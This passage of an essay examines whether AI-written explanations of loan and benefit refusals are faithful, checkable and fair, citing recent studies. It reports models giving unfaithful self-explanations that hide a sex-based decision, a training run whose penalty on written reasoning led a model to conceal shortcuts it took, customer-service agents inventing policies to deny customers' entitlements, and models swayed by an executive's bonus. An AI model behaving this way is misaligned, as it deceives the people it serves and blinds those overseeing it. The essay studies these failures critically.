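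The larger models' edits changed their answers far more reliably here than in the income task, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits in both. One likely reason is that replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes a single word but reverses the meaning, whereas a small rise in income can easily be too little to change the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text remained, but didn't know whether a smaller edit would have worked. Even a valid edit may reveal little about the model, because almost any system would change its answer if someone rewrote a hostile review as praise.

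One of the prompts told the model to list the words responsible for its answer, then change only words on that list. The edits usually kept more of the original text than those made under the other prompts, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt made explanations more convincing but less faithful.

Their detailed figures are more mixed. Compared with the basic prompt, the listing prompt raised validity in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but lowered it in all six that involved a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters or more. For the largest Qwen model, validity on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. The largest LLaMA model did no worse with the listing prompt, so the problem doesn't affect every large model.

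This prompt would have the model name the principal reasons and then write a counterfactual that used only those reasons. The two parts of the letter would agree, but that would not be evidence that either matches the decision, because the same model wrote both. A lender might still find the prompt attractive, because the agreement would make both parts seem reliable.

### Predicting the next decision

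Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether reading a model's explanation helps somebody predict what the model will decide in similar cases, as it should if the explanation is faithful. Their test doesn't require the model to name an exact change.

Suppose the model refuses our applicant, who earns 40,000 and has missed one payment. Another applicant earns 38,000 and has never missed a payment. A reader who knows only about the refusal might expect the second applicant to be refused too, since that applicant earns less. A reader who was also told that the missed payment decided the matter would predict approval. Running the model on the second file shows which prediction is correct.

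The researchers used other AI models as the readers. Each made a prediction without the explanation and another with it, and the measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

Share of error removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The readers predicted GPT-5.2's decisions correctly 72.5% of the time without its explanations and about 82% of the time with them. The error rate therefore fell from 27.5% to about 18%, and the score is the size of that drop, about 35%. A score of 100% would mean that readers could predict every decision when given the explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made their predictions worse.

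The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. On average, each model's explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the error. Some of the remaining error came from randomness in the models' answers. Qwen3-32B's explanations removed 36% of the error, but even a reader who knew what the model usually decided in each case could have removed only 78%.

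Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Its decision depended on sex, even though the principle it cited sounded neutral. If a lender's model behaved like this, an applicant could read a reasonable-sounding explanation and never suspect discrimination.

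This example was not typical. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think most failures occurred because it was hard to describe how the model used the most relevant facts, rather than because of any attempt to hide bias.

The results also varied by subject. Explanations removed 43% of the error for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Explanations may therefore be least reliable for decisions that require judgement, which is where the argument for stating the best case is strongest. But dilemmas about whom a car should kill are a poor proxy for insurance decisions, so this needs testing on real claims.

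### How much a model knows about itself

An explanation might help readers just because it is sensible, even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Readers did slightly better with the originals. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the originals removed 35.9% of the error and the substitutes removed 31.7%.

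The researchers take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. The result held even when the substitute came from a stronger model. But the substitutes gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit in every family of models, so an informed outsider could have provided most of what readers learned.

A benefits agency might score claims with one system and have a language model write the reasons, which is the arrangement Pasquale and Malgieri condemn. If the two systems tend to weigh facts alike, the reasons might predict the agency's later decisions fairly well, but they would still be guesses about why the first system scored a particular claim as it did.

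Part of the benefit also came from correcting a common mistake. Without an explanation, the weaker readers often predicted that the decision would change when it stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved that error. The two strongest readers gained only about five percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. People who read refusal letters may not make the same mistake, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues didn't test any.

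### Knowing what counted but not how much

The two experiments tested different kinds of knowledge, so their results can be consistent even though models failed badly at explaining themselves in one and did reasonably well in the other. A model may be able to report that a missed payment counted heavily against an applicant, which helps a reader predict other decisions. Naming the lowest income that would bring approval also requires precise information about where the model's answer changes.

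The prediction test rarely required such precision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues sorted numbers into broad bands, such as ages from 40 to 50, so the two cases in a pair never differed by a few hundred pounds of income. Editing a film review doesn't require it either, because changing a single word can take the text well past the point where the answer changes. The measure of error removed is also an average, so an explanation can be useful across a thousand cases and still mislead an applicant who acts on it.

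A lender could therefore put more trust in a model's account of which facts mattered than in the figures it gives, but both need checking. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, are about a year old. More recent models may do better, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues found no steady improvement with size among the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. A lender should test the explanations its model gives for its own applications.

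### Penalties on what a model writes

Training can unintentionally make explanations less faithful. In October 2026, Google described a training run that penalized the model for earning high scores without doing the task properly. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Over the course of the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't depend on the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the text caused the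 omissions.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives a small run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was separate from any model Google released, and it concerned reasoning written during a task rather than explanations for the public.

A lender could make the same mistake with refusal letters. Suppose it doesn't want postcodes to count, so its staff give low ratings to letters that cite the applicant's postcode as a reason. If the lender trains the model on those ratings, the model may learn to leave postcodes out of its letters while still using them to decide. It would be safer to train the model to give the same decision when only the postcode changes. A lender could also use the same ratings deliberately to hide its reasons.

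### Checking a counterfactual before sending it

A counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the decision, is the easiest text to check because the lender can test it. Before sending the letter, the lender should make that change in a copy of the file, run the same version of the model in a fresh session, and see whether the decision is reversed.

The lender can also find the right figure without relying on the model's knowledge of itself. Suppose the model wrote that an income of 41,000 would have been enough. The lender tries it and the model still refuses. The lender then tries 80,000, and the model approves. The point where the answer changes lies between the recorded income of 40,000 and 80,000, and the lender can narrow it down by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range:

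| Income tested | Model's answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Approve | 40,000 to 60,000 |
| 50,000 | Approve | 40,000 to 50,000 |
| 45,000 | Approve | 40,000 to 45,000 |
| 42,500 | Approve | 40,000 to 42,500 |
| 41,250 | Refuse | 41,250 to 42,500 |
| 41,875 | Refuse | 41,875 to 42,500 |

After six tests, the lender can write that an income of 42,500 would have brought approval, and knows that this is within 625 of the lowest sufficient figure. It would then run the same search on debt and years in the job, and choose which changes to mention. The method assumes that once income is high enough, more income never leads to a refusal. The lender can check this by testing a few higher figures.

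Because a language model's answers vary between runs, a single run proves little. If the model approves an income of 42,500 in only 14 of 20 runs, "we would have approved it" is too strong. The lender could look for an income that the model approves in nearly every run, or say that approval would have been likely. It should also run the original application 20 times. If the model approves it in six of those runs, the refusal depended partly on chance, and the applicant has a good reason to ask for a new decision. Llama 3.3's predictions in the income task varied only in a narrow band around the point where its answer changed, so chance would mostly affect close cases.

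These checks might take a few hundred runs for each refusal, which would probably cost much less than half an hour of a reviewer's time. A regulator with access to the system could run them on a sample of letters, but an applicant can't because the lender controls the model.

### Testing the principal reasons

Principal reasons are also claims about causes, but testing them by removing one factor at a time can give the wrong answer. Under the original formula, another applicant has the same income and years in the job, but a debt of 30,000 and two missed payments. The score is 1.6 + 0.2 − 1.5 − 1.6 = −1.3. Without the missed payments it would be 0.3, and without the debt it would be 0.2, so the lender would refuse in either case. This would suggest that neither factor mattered, yet removing both raises the score to 1.8, and the applicant gets the loan.

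If a lender uses a formula, it can see how removing a factor changes the score even when the decision stays the same. A language model that only answers "approve" or "refuse" gives no score, so the lender has to remove factors in combination, or remove each one separately and measure how much the income needed for approval falls.

Omissions are harder to find than false reasons. In the dilemma about the car, GPT-5.2's explanation gave readers no reason to suspect that sex mattered. The researchers discovered that it did by changing the sex of the people and running the model again. A lender can't test the effect of every fact that a letter leaves out, but it can test those that the law forbids it to use and those it has promised to ignore.

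### Checking a best case against the record

None of these tests can show that a best case is false, because a best case is not a claim about how the model decided. If the lender removes the hospital letter and the model still refuses, the argument is just as good.

The argument has to be true to the record, so someone has to check that the hospital letter is in the file, that it covers the date when the payment was due, and that the file contains no stronger point. Software can match quotations and dates. Checking for a stronger point takes more work, and a second model or a person would have to read the file without seeing the first model's choice.

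Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend something similar for decisions that people make with AI. They would have models present evidence for and against each option, and have the person evaluate these explanations as arguments while deciding. They also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but I think that depends on what the person does with it. An applicant who gives up a job because of a letter needs it to be right about how the model decides, while one who sends the hospital letter to a reviewer needs only a sound argument and a genuine document.

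If the lender adds "we took your hospital stay into account", it is making a claim about the decision, and that claim needs its own test. The lender could replace the hospital letter in a copy of the file with an unrelated letter of similar length, then search again for the lowest income at which the model approves the application. Suppose the applicant needs 42,500 with the hospital letter and 44,000 with the unrelated one. Including the hospital stay then lowered the required income by about 1,500, which supports the claim. If the figure is 42,500 both times, the model seems to have given the stay no weight, and the lender should delete the sentence.

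The lender can test its answer to the argument in the same way. If it writes that the hospital stay didn't excuse the missed payment because the bill arrived three weeks earlier, it can change the bill's date to fall during the stay. The model should then approve the loan, or at least require a lower income. If nothing changes, the date of the bill was probably not why the argument failed.

A lender whose model writes the best case for an applicant before deciding can test whether that argument affects the decision. It could take a few hundred old applications, replace the argument the model wrote with a deliberately weak one, and let the model continue to its decision. If the decisions stay the same even for borderline applications, the argument isn't affecting them. The test must keep the prompts the lender normally uses, because asking a model to explain itself can change its answers.

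Such tests can show that the hospital letter affected the decision, but not whether it got the weight it deserved. A model that treated the hospital stay as equivalent to 1,500 of income may have given it far too little weight, and the applicant would have to argue that with a reviewer.

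## Whether the decider can write the explanation to suit itself

A refusal letter can be accurate in every sentence and still discourage an appeal that would succeed. In the loan example, the lender can choose between two true statements:

> We would have approved your application if you earned 2,500 more a year.

> We would have approved your application if you had not missed a payment.

An applicant who reads the first statement will probably look for better pay and may apply again in a year, while one who reads the second may well remember the hospital stay and ask for a review. A lender that wants fewer reviews can send everybody the first statement without lying.

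Mittelstadt and colleagues warned in 2019 that whoever explains a decision can choose an explanation that steers people away from contesting it. A lender can't detect this by running the model again if the explanation is true. When a rejected applicant is told "earn 2,500 more", a second run can confirm that the extra income would have changed the decision, but not why that explanation was chosen over another. The same test does expose false explanations, which Mayne and colleagues found are common. Language models often name a change that would not have altered their decision.

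This can happen without anyone at the lender planning it. Suppose the staff try several versions of the letter and keep the one that brings the fewest complaints, because they assume people complain when a letter is unclear. They could easily end up keeping the version that never mentions missed payments.

### Many true explanations to choose from

Real credit models allow far more choice of explanation than a formula with four terms. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied a common type of model to German Credit, a standard dataset that describes borrowers by 20 features. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Such a long list helps developers debug their own model. But a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and Bordt and colleagues argue that no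 principle settles which explanation the lender should give.

The lender also chooses which model to use before it refuses anyone. Bordt and colleagues used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit dataset, then tried them on a second model that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half still worked. A lender with two equally accurate models could therefore use the one whose explanations are more convenient.

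Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, say that a provider cherry-picks if it gives an explanation that isn't the best available under a criterion fixed in advance. In their example, a lender tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the second explanation.

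Such a rule wouldn't help our loan applicant. Each of the four explanations changes one fact (the income, the debt, the years in the job or the missed payment), so they tie and the lender can send whichever it likes. A lender can also look at the options first and then announce a criterion that favours the one it wants. "Fewest changes" and "smallest total change" are both respectable criteria, and they often pick different explanations.

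Hinns and colleagues used census data to test whether an auditor would notice a provider secretly avoiding any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's full code and compared each explanation with the best one available. When the provider claimed to minimise the total change, ten cases were enough to show that something was wrong. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, none of the first ten cases showed a problem, and only 8 of the first 100 did.

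An auditor with less access has a harder job, because many search methods involve chance. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. An auditor who saw only the results could not have told deliberate avoidance from luck.

### Models and explanations built to look fair

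A dishonest organisation could go further and build the model so that its explanations mislead. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how this could deceive an auditor who checks for discrimination by comparing how much people in two groups would have to change to get a better result. One of the paper's models predicted violent crime in American communities. The average change required looked almost the same for mostly Black communities (35.7 on the researchers' scale) and for the others (35.3). But when the model's owner made a small, prearranged alteration to the other communities' data before searching for the required changes, their average fell to 1.8.

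On the German Credit dataset, similar models roughly halved the change that men needed. The manipulation barely reduced accuracy, which was 80.9% for the crime model and 81.2% for an ordinary one.

The manipulation works because common search methods improve a file in small steps and stop when no small step helps. They can stop at a solution far from the original file when a much closer one exists, and the researchers trained the models to cause this. The explanations could still list changes that would have altered the result, so checking their validity would not reveal the problem.

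Slack and colleagues found partial defences. Adding random noise to the starting point cut the hidden advantage to 1.2 times, but accuracy fell to about 75%. Using fewer features in the search or a smaller model also helped. They call for methods that are guaranteed to find the best explanation. Ustun and colleagues' software already does this for linear models, so a lender using such a model would find it hard to fool an auditor who used the software.

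A decider can also deceive people by keeping an unfair model and giving a false account of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote software that looks for short lists of rules that imitate a model while treating two groups more equally. They tried it on a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The model's rate of favourable predictions was 13 percentage points higher for men than for women. The software found a list of rules that matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A company could show that list to an auditor as if it were an honest summary of its model.

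Deceiving one person is easier, because the rules only have to reproduce the result for that person. For each of 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction, the researchers' software found rules that gave the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

Our lender could write, "We refuse applicants who owe more than 10,000 and have spent less than three years in their job." This fits the applicant and sounds sensible, but it isn't how the formula works. Someone with the same income, debt and job record but no missed payment would score 1.2 and get the loan. The applicant could learn this only by finding such a person.

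Comparing cases may not always expose a misleading explanation. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations can also fit people outside the group they were made for, and even other models.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but a regulator also has reason to read the explanations, because they influence who appeals. A lender could treat men and women identically and still send income advice to everyone who had a good excuse for a missed payment, which tests of its decisions would not reveal.

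### Language models that work for the decider

A lender that uses a language model to write its letters may get explanations that suit the lender without building anything special. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including health insurance claims and retail refunds. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. The researchers counted false claims only when the model had answered correctly and the company owed the customer something, so ignorance could not explain a false denial.

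In one version, the model had a private business reason to prefer the company's outcome, but no instruction to lie. In another, its instructions were to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. The table gives the share of cases with a false claim when the simulated customer began with a medium level of trust:

| Model | Business reason only | Instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
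| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 37.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2% | 85.9% |

Across all 18 models, the averages were about 24% and 69%. Outside debt collection, at least 82% of the lies in each field involved an invented policy. More trusting customers caught fewer lies. For the 11 models that lied most under the business incentive, the most suspicious customers detected 72% of those lies and the most trusting detected 32%. The customers were also language models, so these percentages don't reliably show how many lies people would catch.

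The main measure counted false claims, so a model that scored 0% might still leave the hospital letter out of a refusal. The researchers also fine-tuned some models on examples graded for successful deception. Those models didn't lie more often when they had a business incentive, but their lies in ordinary conversations succeeded more often. An auditor who only counted false statements would miss that change.

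A model can also serve the wrong interest openly. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examined business recommendations that could affect the pay of the person the model reported to. In one trial, the model worked out that ending a research programme would save $75,000, lifting the company's income above a target and earning the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. It then reminded itself to be objective. The study notes that models can cite such a bonus as a business reason without recognising it as an interest they should set aside. A lender's model that knows reviews are expensive might similarly treat the cost as a good reason to recommend a higher income and leave out the missed payment.

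Language models also write well enough to make a bad explanation convincing. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations, and participants trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as ordinary explanations of right ones. The most effective explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. An applicant therefore can't tell whether a refusal is justified from how professional the explanation sounds.

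### A best case that discourages an appeal

A lender that has to state the best case can still pick a weak argument:

> The strongest argument for approving your application is your steady income. However, your income is not high enough to outweigh your debt and missed payment.

The only false word is "strongest". If the lender wrote "one argument" instead, the paragraph would be true. The applicant would probably still conclude that somebody had searched the file and found nothing better.

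Even a strong argument can help the lender if an answer follows it. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) compared one-sided messages with messages that also raised opposing arguments. They used 17 messages and found a consistent order: messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them persuaded people most, one-sided messages came second, and messages that raised opposing arguments without refuting them persuaded people least.

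Allen's 1991 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found the same order. O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis found the same order for topics other than advertising. It also found that people considered the messages with a refutation more credible than one-sided ones.

These findings are awkward for those who want the lender to state the best case for approval and explain why it failed, because that is the most persuasive of the three formats. A lender that hoped to prevent appeals might adopt it voluntarily. If the lender left the argument unanswered, the refusal would probably be less persuasive than an ordinary one-sided letter, but the applicant wouldn't know what to dispute.

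The effect is probably modest. A later review of 1,149 studies found that 30 such choices in message design typically made little difference, and that the choice that worked better on average could do worse in a particular case. Most people also have more at stake in their own loan than in the topic of an experiment, so they may examine the answer more closely.

The risk is smaller if the lender has to give a reason the applicant can check. If the lender claims the bill arrived before the hospital stay, an applicant with a later postmark could disprove it. A vague answer may be just as discouraging while giving the applicant nothing to disprove.

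### Taking the choice away from the lender

A second model could write the best case, so that the system that refused the loan would not have to argue against its own decision. But this achieves little if the lender chooses the second model, writes its instructions and decides which documents it sees. Models differed widely in the customer-service tests, so a lender could look for one that suited it. The findings of *Loyalty Capture* suggest that the second model should also report to someone other than the lender. A public body could choose the model and its instructions, and the lender would supply only the file. The lender could still leave documents out, so the applicant would need to see a list of what the file contained.

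Several counterfactuals are better than one, but only if the lender can't choose which to leave out. A letter could list all three changes the applicant can make and still omit the missed payment, so a regulator could require every letter to include the fact that counted most against the applicant.

Hinns and colleagues also prefer fixed procedures to attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. They recommend that others be able to reproduce an explanation, which means fixing the method, the tie-breaking rule and any random settings. A lender that designed its own procedure could still try dozens of them in private and register the one that produced the most convenient letters. A standard procedure for all lenders would prevent this.

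Slack and colleagues trained their models so that a search method they already knew would give misleading results. A lender could do the same with a standard procedure once it is published. To guard against this, a regulator could publish the procedure for letters but keep some of its own tests secret.

Making favourable findings binding on appeal, as American law on veterans' benefits does, would stop the lender from changing its story, but the lender could leave out a finding to avoid being bound by it. Legislators could respond with a rule that if the letter ignored a document in the file, the reviewer would accept what the document showed unless the lender produced evidence against it. Lenders would then have a reason to mention the hospital letter, but they might also mention every other document, however trivial, and make the letter too long to be useful.

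### Keeping records and checking them

Mittelstadt and colleagues ask what records an automated system must keep so that people can contest its decisions and auditors can examine them later. For an auditor to detect a self-serving choice of explanation, the lender would have to keep not only the letter it sent but also the file as it stood at the time of the decision, the model's version and instructions, every explanation it generated and any edits by staff. The auditor could then see that the software found four routes to approval and that the lender's template always dropped the missed payment. The lender should also keep any tests of how different letters affected the number of appeals.

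A lender's records can't show what it tried elsewhere and never stored, so auditors need evidence that doesn't come from the lender. The most useful is a fresh review of the case. A regulator could choose refusals at random and have independent reviewers read each file before they see the letter. The reviewers would write down the strongest point for the applicant and whether they would reverse the decision. Suppose they reversed 20 of 200 refusals. If 16 of those 20 letters had left out the point that decided the review, the lender's letters would be hiding good cases. If only two had, the letters would mostly be telling applicants the best case in their favour.

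The sample must include people who never appealed. If "earn 2,500 more" discourages people from asking for a review, the lender's appeal files will contain few of the people misled by that explanation. The sample must also be large enough to be likely to include a faulty letter. If 8% of a lender's letters contain a detectable fault, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of containing none of them. With a sample of 50, the chance is below 2%.

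AI could make larger audits affordable, but an AI auditor that starts with the lender's account may accept it too easily. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found this problem in models that judged answers to questions about images. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tested models on sales conversations in which someone claimed that a deal was acceptable. Whether it was depended on the company's price list and installation policy, which were not in the transcript. Models that read only the transcript tended to approve the deal. Of 31 false claims, a model caught two through its own reasoning and 28 under a procedure that gave it a different task. An AI auditor of refusals should work from the whole file and record its view before it reads the letter.

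Even a good audit can't always tell a deliberate omission from a careless one, though the difference hardly matters to the applicant whose hospital letter was left out. Reviewers may also learn something that was never in the file, such as the closed credit card, and the lender shouldn't have to answer for omitting that. An audit of 200 cases also doesn't help the thousands of people outside the sample. If it reveals a pattern, the regulator could make the lender search its past refusals for the same omission, write again to the people affected and give them a new chance to appeal.

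## Whether it helps the person who receives it

A letter can give true, honestly chosen reasons and still do little for the recipient. It might help them understand the decision, see it as fair, contest it if it is wrong, or get a better result later, but a letter that does one of these may not do the others. For example, a loan applicant whose letter says to earn 2,500 more may understand it and think it fair, yet never contest a refusal that was wrong. Researchers have mostly measured understanding and perceived fairness, usually by asking people to imagine a refusal.

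### Understanding the decision

People tend to say that an explanation helps. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people an invented case in which a bank refuses a loan to a customer called Kim. About half read only the result, and the rest also read an explanation, including changes that would have helped Kim. Leaving aside variation due to the other features of the case, explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in how people rated the bank's information, a large effect for this kind of experiment. The effect was strongest on ratings of whether the information was thorough (29%) and weakest on ratings of whether it would make Kim understand the decision (7%). Of the 134 people who saw an explanation, 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to follow.

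Tests of what people have learned give weaker results. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation of the model's predictions, and another saw how much each feature of the house mattered. A third group got a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, and a fourth got one with ranges of values. Only the group with ranges made significantly better estimates than the group with no explanation. The improvement with single-value counterfactuals, which are what most software produces, was not significant (p = 0.079).

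The researchers then removed the AI's predictions and explanations and asked people to guess what the model would predict for other houses. No group did significantly better than any other, so the explanations had taught people little about how the model worked. Röber and colleagues found a significant difference between ranges and no explanation, but not between ranges and the other kinds of explanation, although they conclude that ranges are superior. A lender could still easily write "any income of 42,500 or more would have been enough" instead of "2,500 more", once it had checked that this was true.

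In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessed loan applications with an AI's help, and those who saw counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who saw no explanation. This result may not carry over to applicants, because the participants were acting as lenders, while an applicant has only one file to think about and knows it well.

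### Thinking the decision fair

In the largest experiment on fairness, a German study called *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people read three official letters. The letters refused a refugee who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. In half of the groups, a person had signed the letters, and in the other half, the letters said the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave only the result, while others added one of four texts. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7.

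| Text added to the refusal | Rise in fairness, human decision | Rise in fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and the cause of this refusal | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| The criteria and a counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |

Causes and counterfactuals did about equally well except in the daycare case, where the cause (no places left at the centres the mother chose) did significantly better than the counterfactual (she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away). Perhaps readers thought the counterfactual implied she was at fault. People rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones throughout, but the gap was less than half as wide when the letter included reasons specific to the case.

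An earlier British study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), compared a wider range of explanations. It divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Each person read 12 fictional cases in which a computer had decided against somebody, for example by refusing a loan or freezing a bank account. One group saw no explanations. The other groups saw either the weight of each factor, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. With few exceptions, how fair people found the decisions did not differ significantly between these four styles.

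The styles did differ when another 65 people saw all four applied to the same person. The similar past case did worst, especially compared with the explanation that named changes. Most refused applicants receive only one letter, so the first result probably better predicts how they would react. But with only 65 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Yurrita and colleagues also varied whether Kim could contest the refusal and whether a human expert had overseen it. A right to contest made the process seem fairer, whether or not Kim had received an explanation, and accounted for 14% of the variation in fairness ratings. Yet even with that right, people thought Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's voice averaged −1.84 without a right to contest and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

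That last result seems to conflict with a newer and larger experiment. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems. They were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision, which they valued about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A right to human review after a rejection added 16 points, and a meaningful explanation added 13.

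The two studies may be compatible. Kim's expert only oversaw the software, whereas the human in the hiring study had the final say. The job seekers also saw two systems side by side, which makes differences easier to notice, as it did in Binns and colleagues' study.

Almost none of this research has used language models to write explanations for the people concerned. The closest is *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), a small study in which job seekers rated feedback from a conversational AI system as significantly fairer than the hiring processes they had been through before. Because they were comparing a demonstration with memories of real rejections, the result may mostly reflect how badly employers treat applicants. Participants who found the feedback easier to act on also tended to find it fairer.

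### Decisions that credit the losing side

Nothing in those experiments resembles a best case. The nearest evidence comes from court judgments. Simon and Scurich (2011), in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, gave 700 people three decisions, each with one of four types of reasoning, and asked them to judge how the court had reached each decision, regardless of the outcome. People could not put the outcome aside, and they found decisions they disagreed with unacceptable.

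Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, more directly tested the effect of acknowledging the loser's argument. In one experiment, 861 Americans watched a video of a police chase that left a driver paralysed. In the other, 1,785 watched one of police shutting down an anti-abortion protest. Everyone then read part of an invented judgment for one side or the other. The even-handed version called the case difficult, said both sides had good arguments, restated the loser's argument as a good point, accepted that the winner had exaggerated, and mentioned long deliberation. The one-sided version said the answer was obvious and the loser's account was wrong.

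Readers of the even-handed version rated the decision as 5% fairer in the first experiment and 3% fairer in the second. Agreeing with the outcome raised fairness ratings by 20% and 33%. The style of reasoning had no significant effect on support for the courts in general. Robinson and Evans checked whether even-handedness mattered more to people who disliked the result, as Simon and Scurich's work had led them to suspect. In the chase experiment, it had a larger effect on liberals than on conservatives who disliked the outcome, but the protest experiment did not replicate this.

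The small effect may understate what a best case could do. About a third of the readers didn't notice the even-handed passages, and the effect was larger among those who noticed them. The topics were politically charged, and Robinson and Evans suggest that even-handedness might matter more in an individual case such as a benefits claim. But they compared the even-handed judgment with an unusually dismissive one, so the gain over an ordinary refusal letter could be even smaller. None of the readers had lost a case themselves. Someone whose own loan is at stake would probably read more carefully, and might also care more about the result.

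In experiments about the US Supreme Court, Bonneau et al. found some evidence that giving reasons, even purely legal ones, may damage the Court's standing among people who disagree with the outcome.

### When a feeling of fairness does harm

If a best case did make refusals seem much fairer, it could save people who were rightly refused from spending weeks on a hopeless appeal, but it could also discourage people who were wrongly refused from making an appeal that would have succeeded. Fairness ratings don't distinguish between these situations, and none of these experiments compared ratings of correct and mistaken refusals.

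People's sense of fairness seems to respond even to things that can't help them. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, the statement about applicable regulations contained no information about the reader's case. Yet when a person had signed the refusal, the statement raised perceived fairness nearly half as much as giving the real cause did. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued a right of appeal no more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%. They cite older research in which people judged a decision fairer after having their say, even when they spoke too late to change it. An employer could therefore earn some goodwill with an appeal process that never reverses a decision.

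Counterfactuals may have this effect too. One participant in Binns and colleagues' lab interviews thought it fair to refuse a man a £5,000 loan because the letter said that an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough. The participant thought it right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". If the loan applicant reacted the same way, nobody would look at the hospital letter.

Other participants in those interviews complained that the computer knew nothing of people's circumstances. One wondered whether a man who had failed to repay a loan had become terminally ill. Such objections came up particularly when the explanation was a similar past case, the style that scored worst for fairness. But our applicant needs to have the same thought, that there may be a reason for a missed payment. An explanation that scores badly for fairness may therefore be a good one for somebody with grounds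 to appeal.

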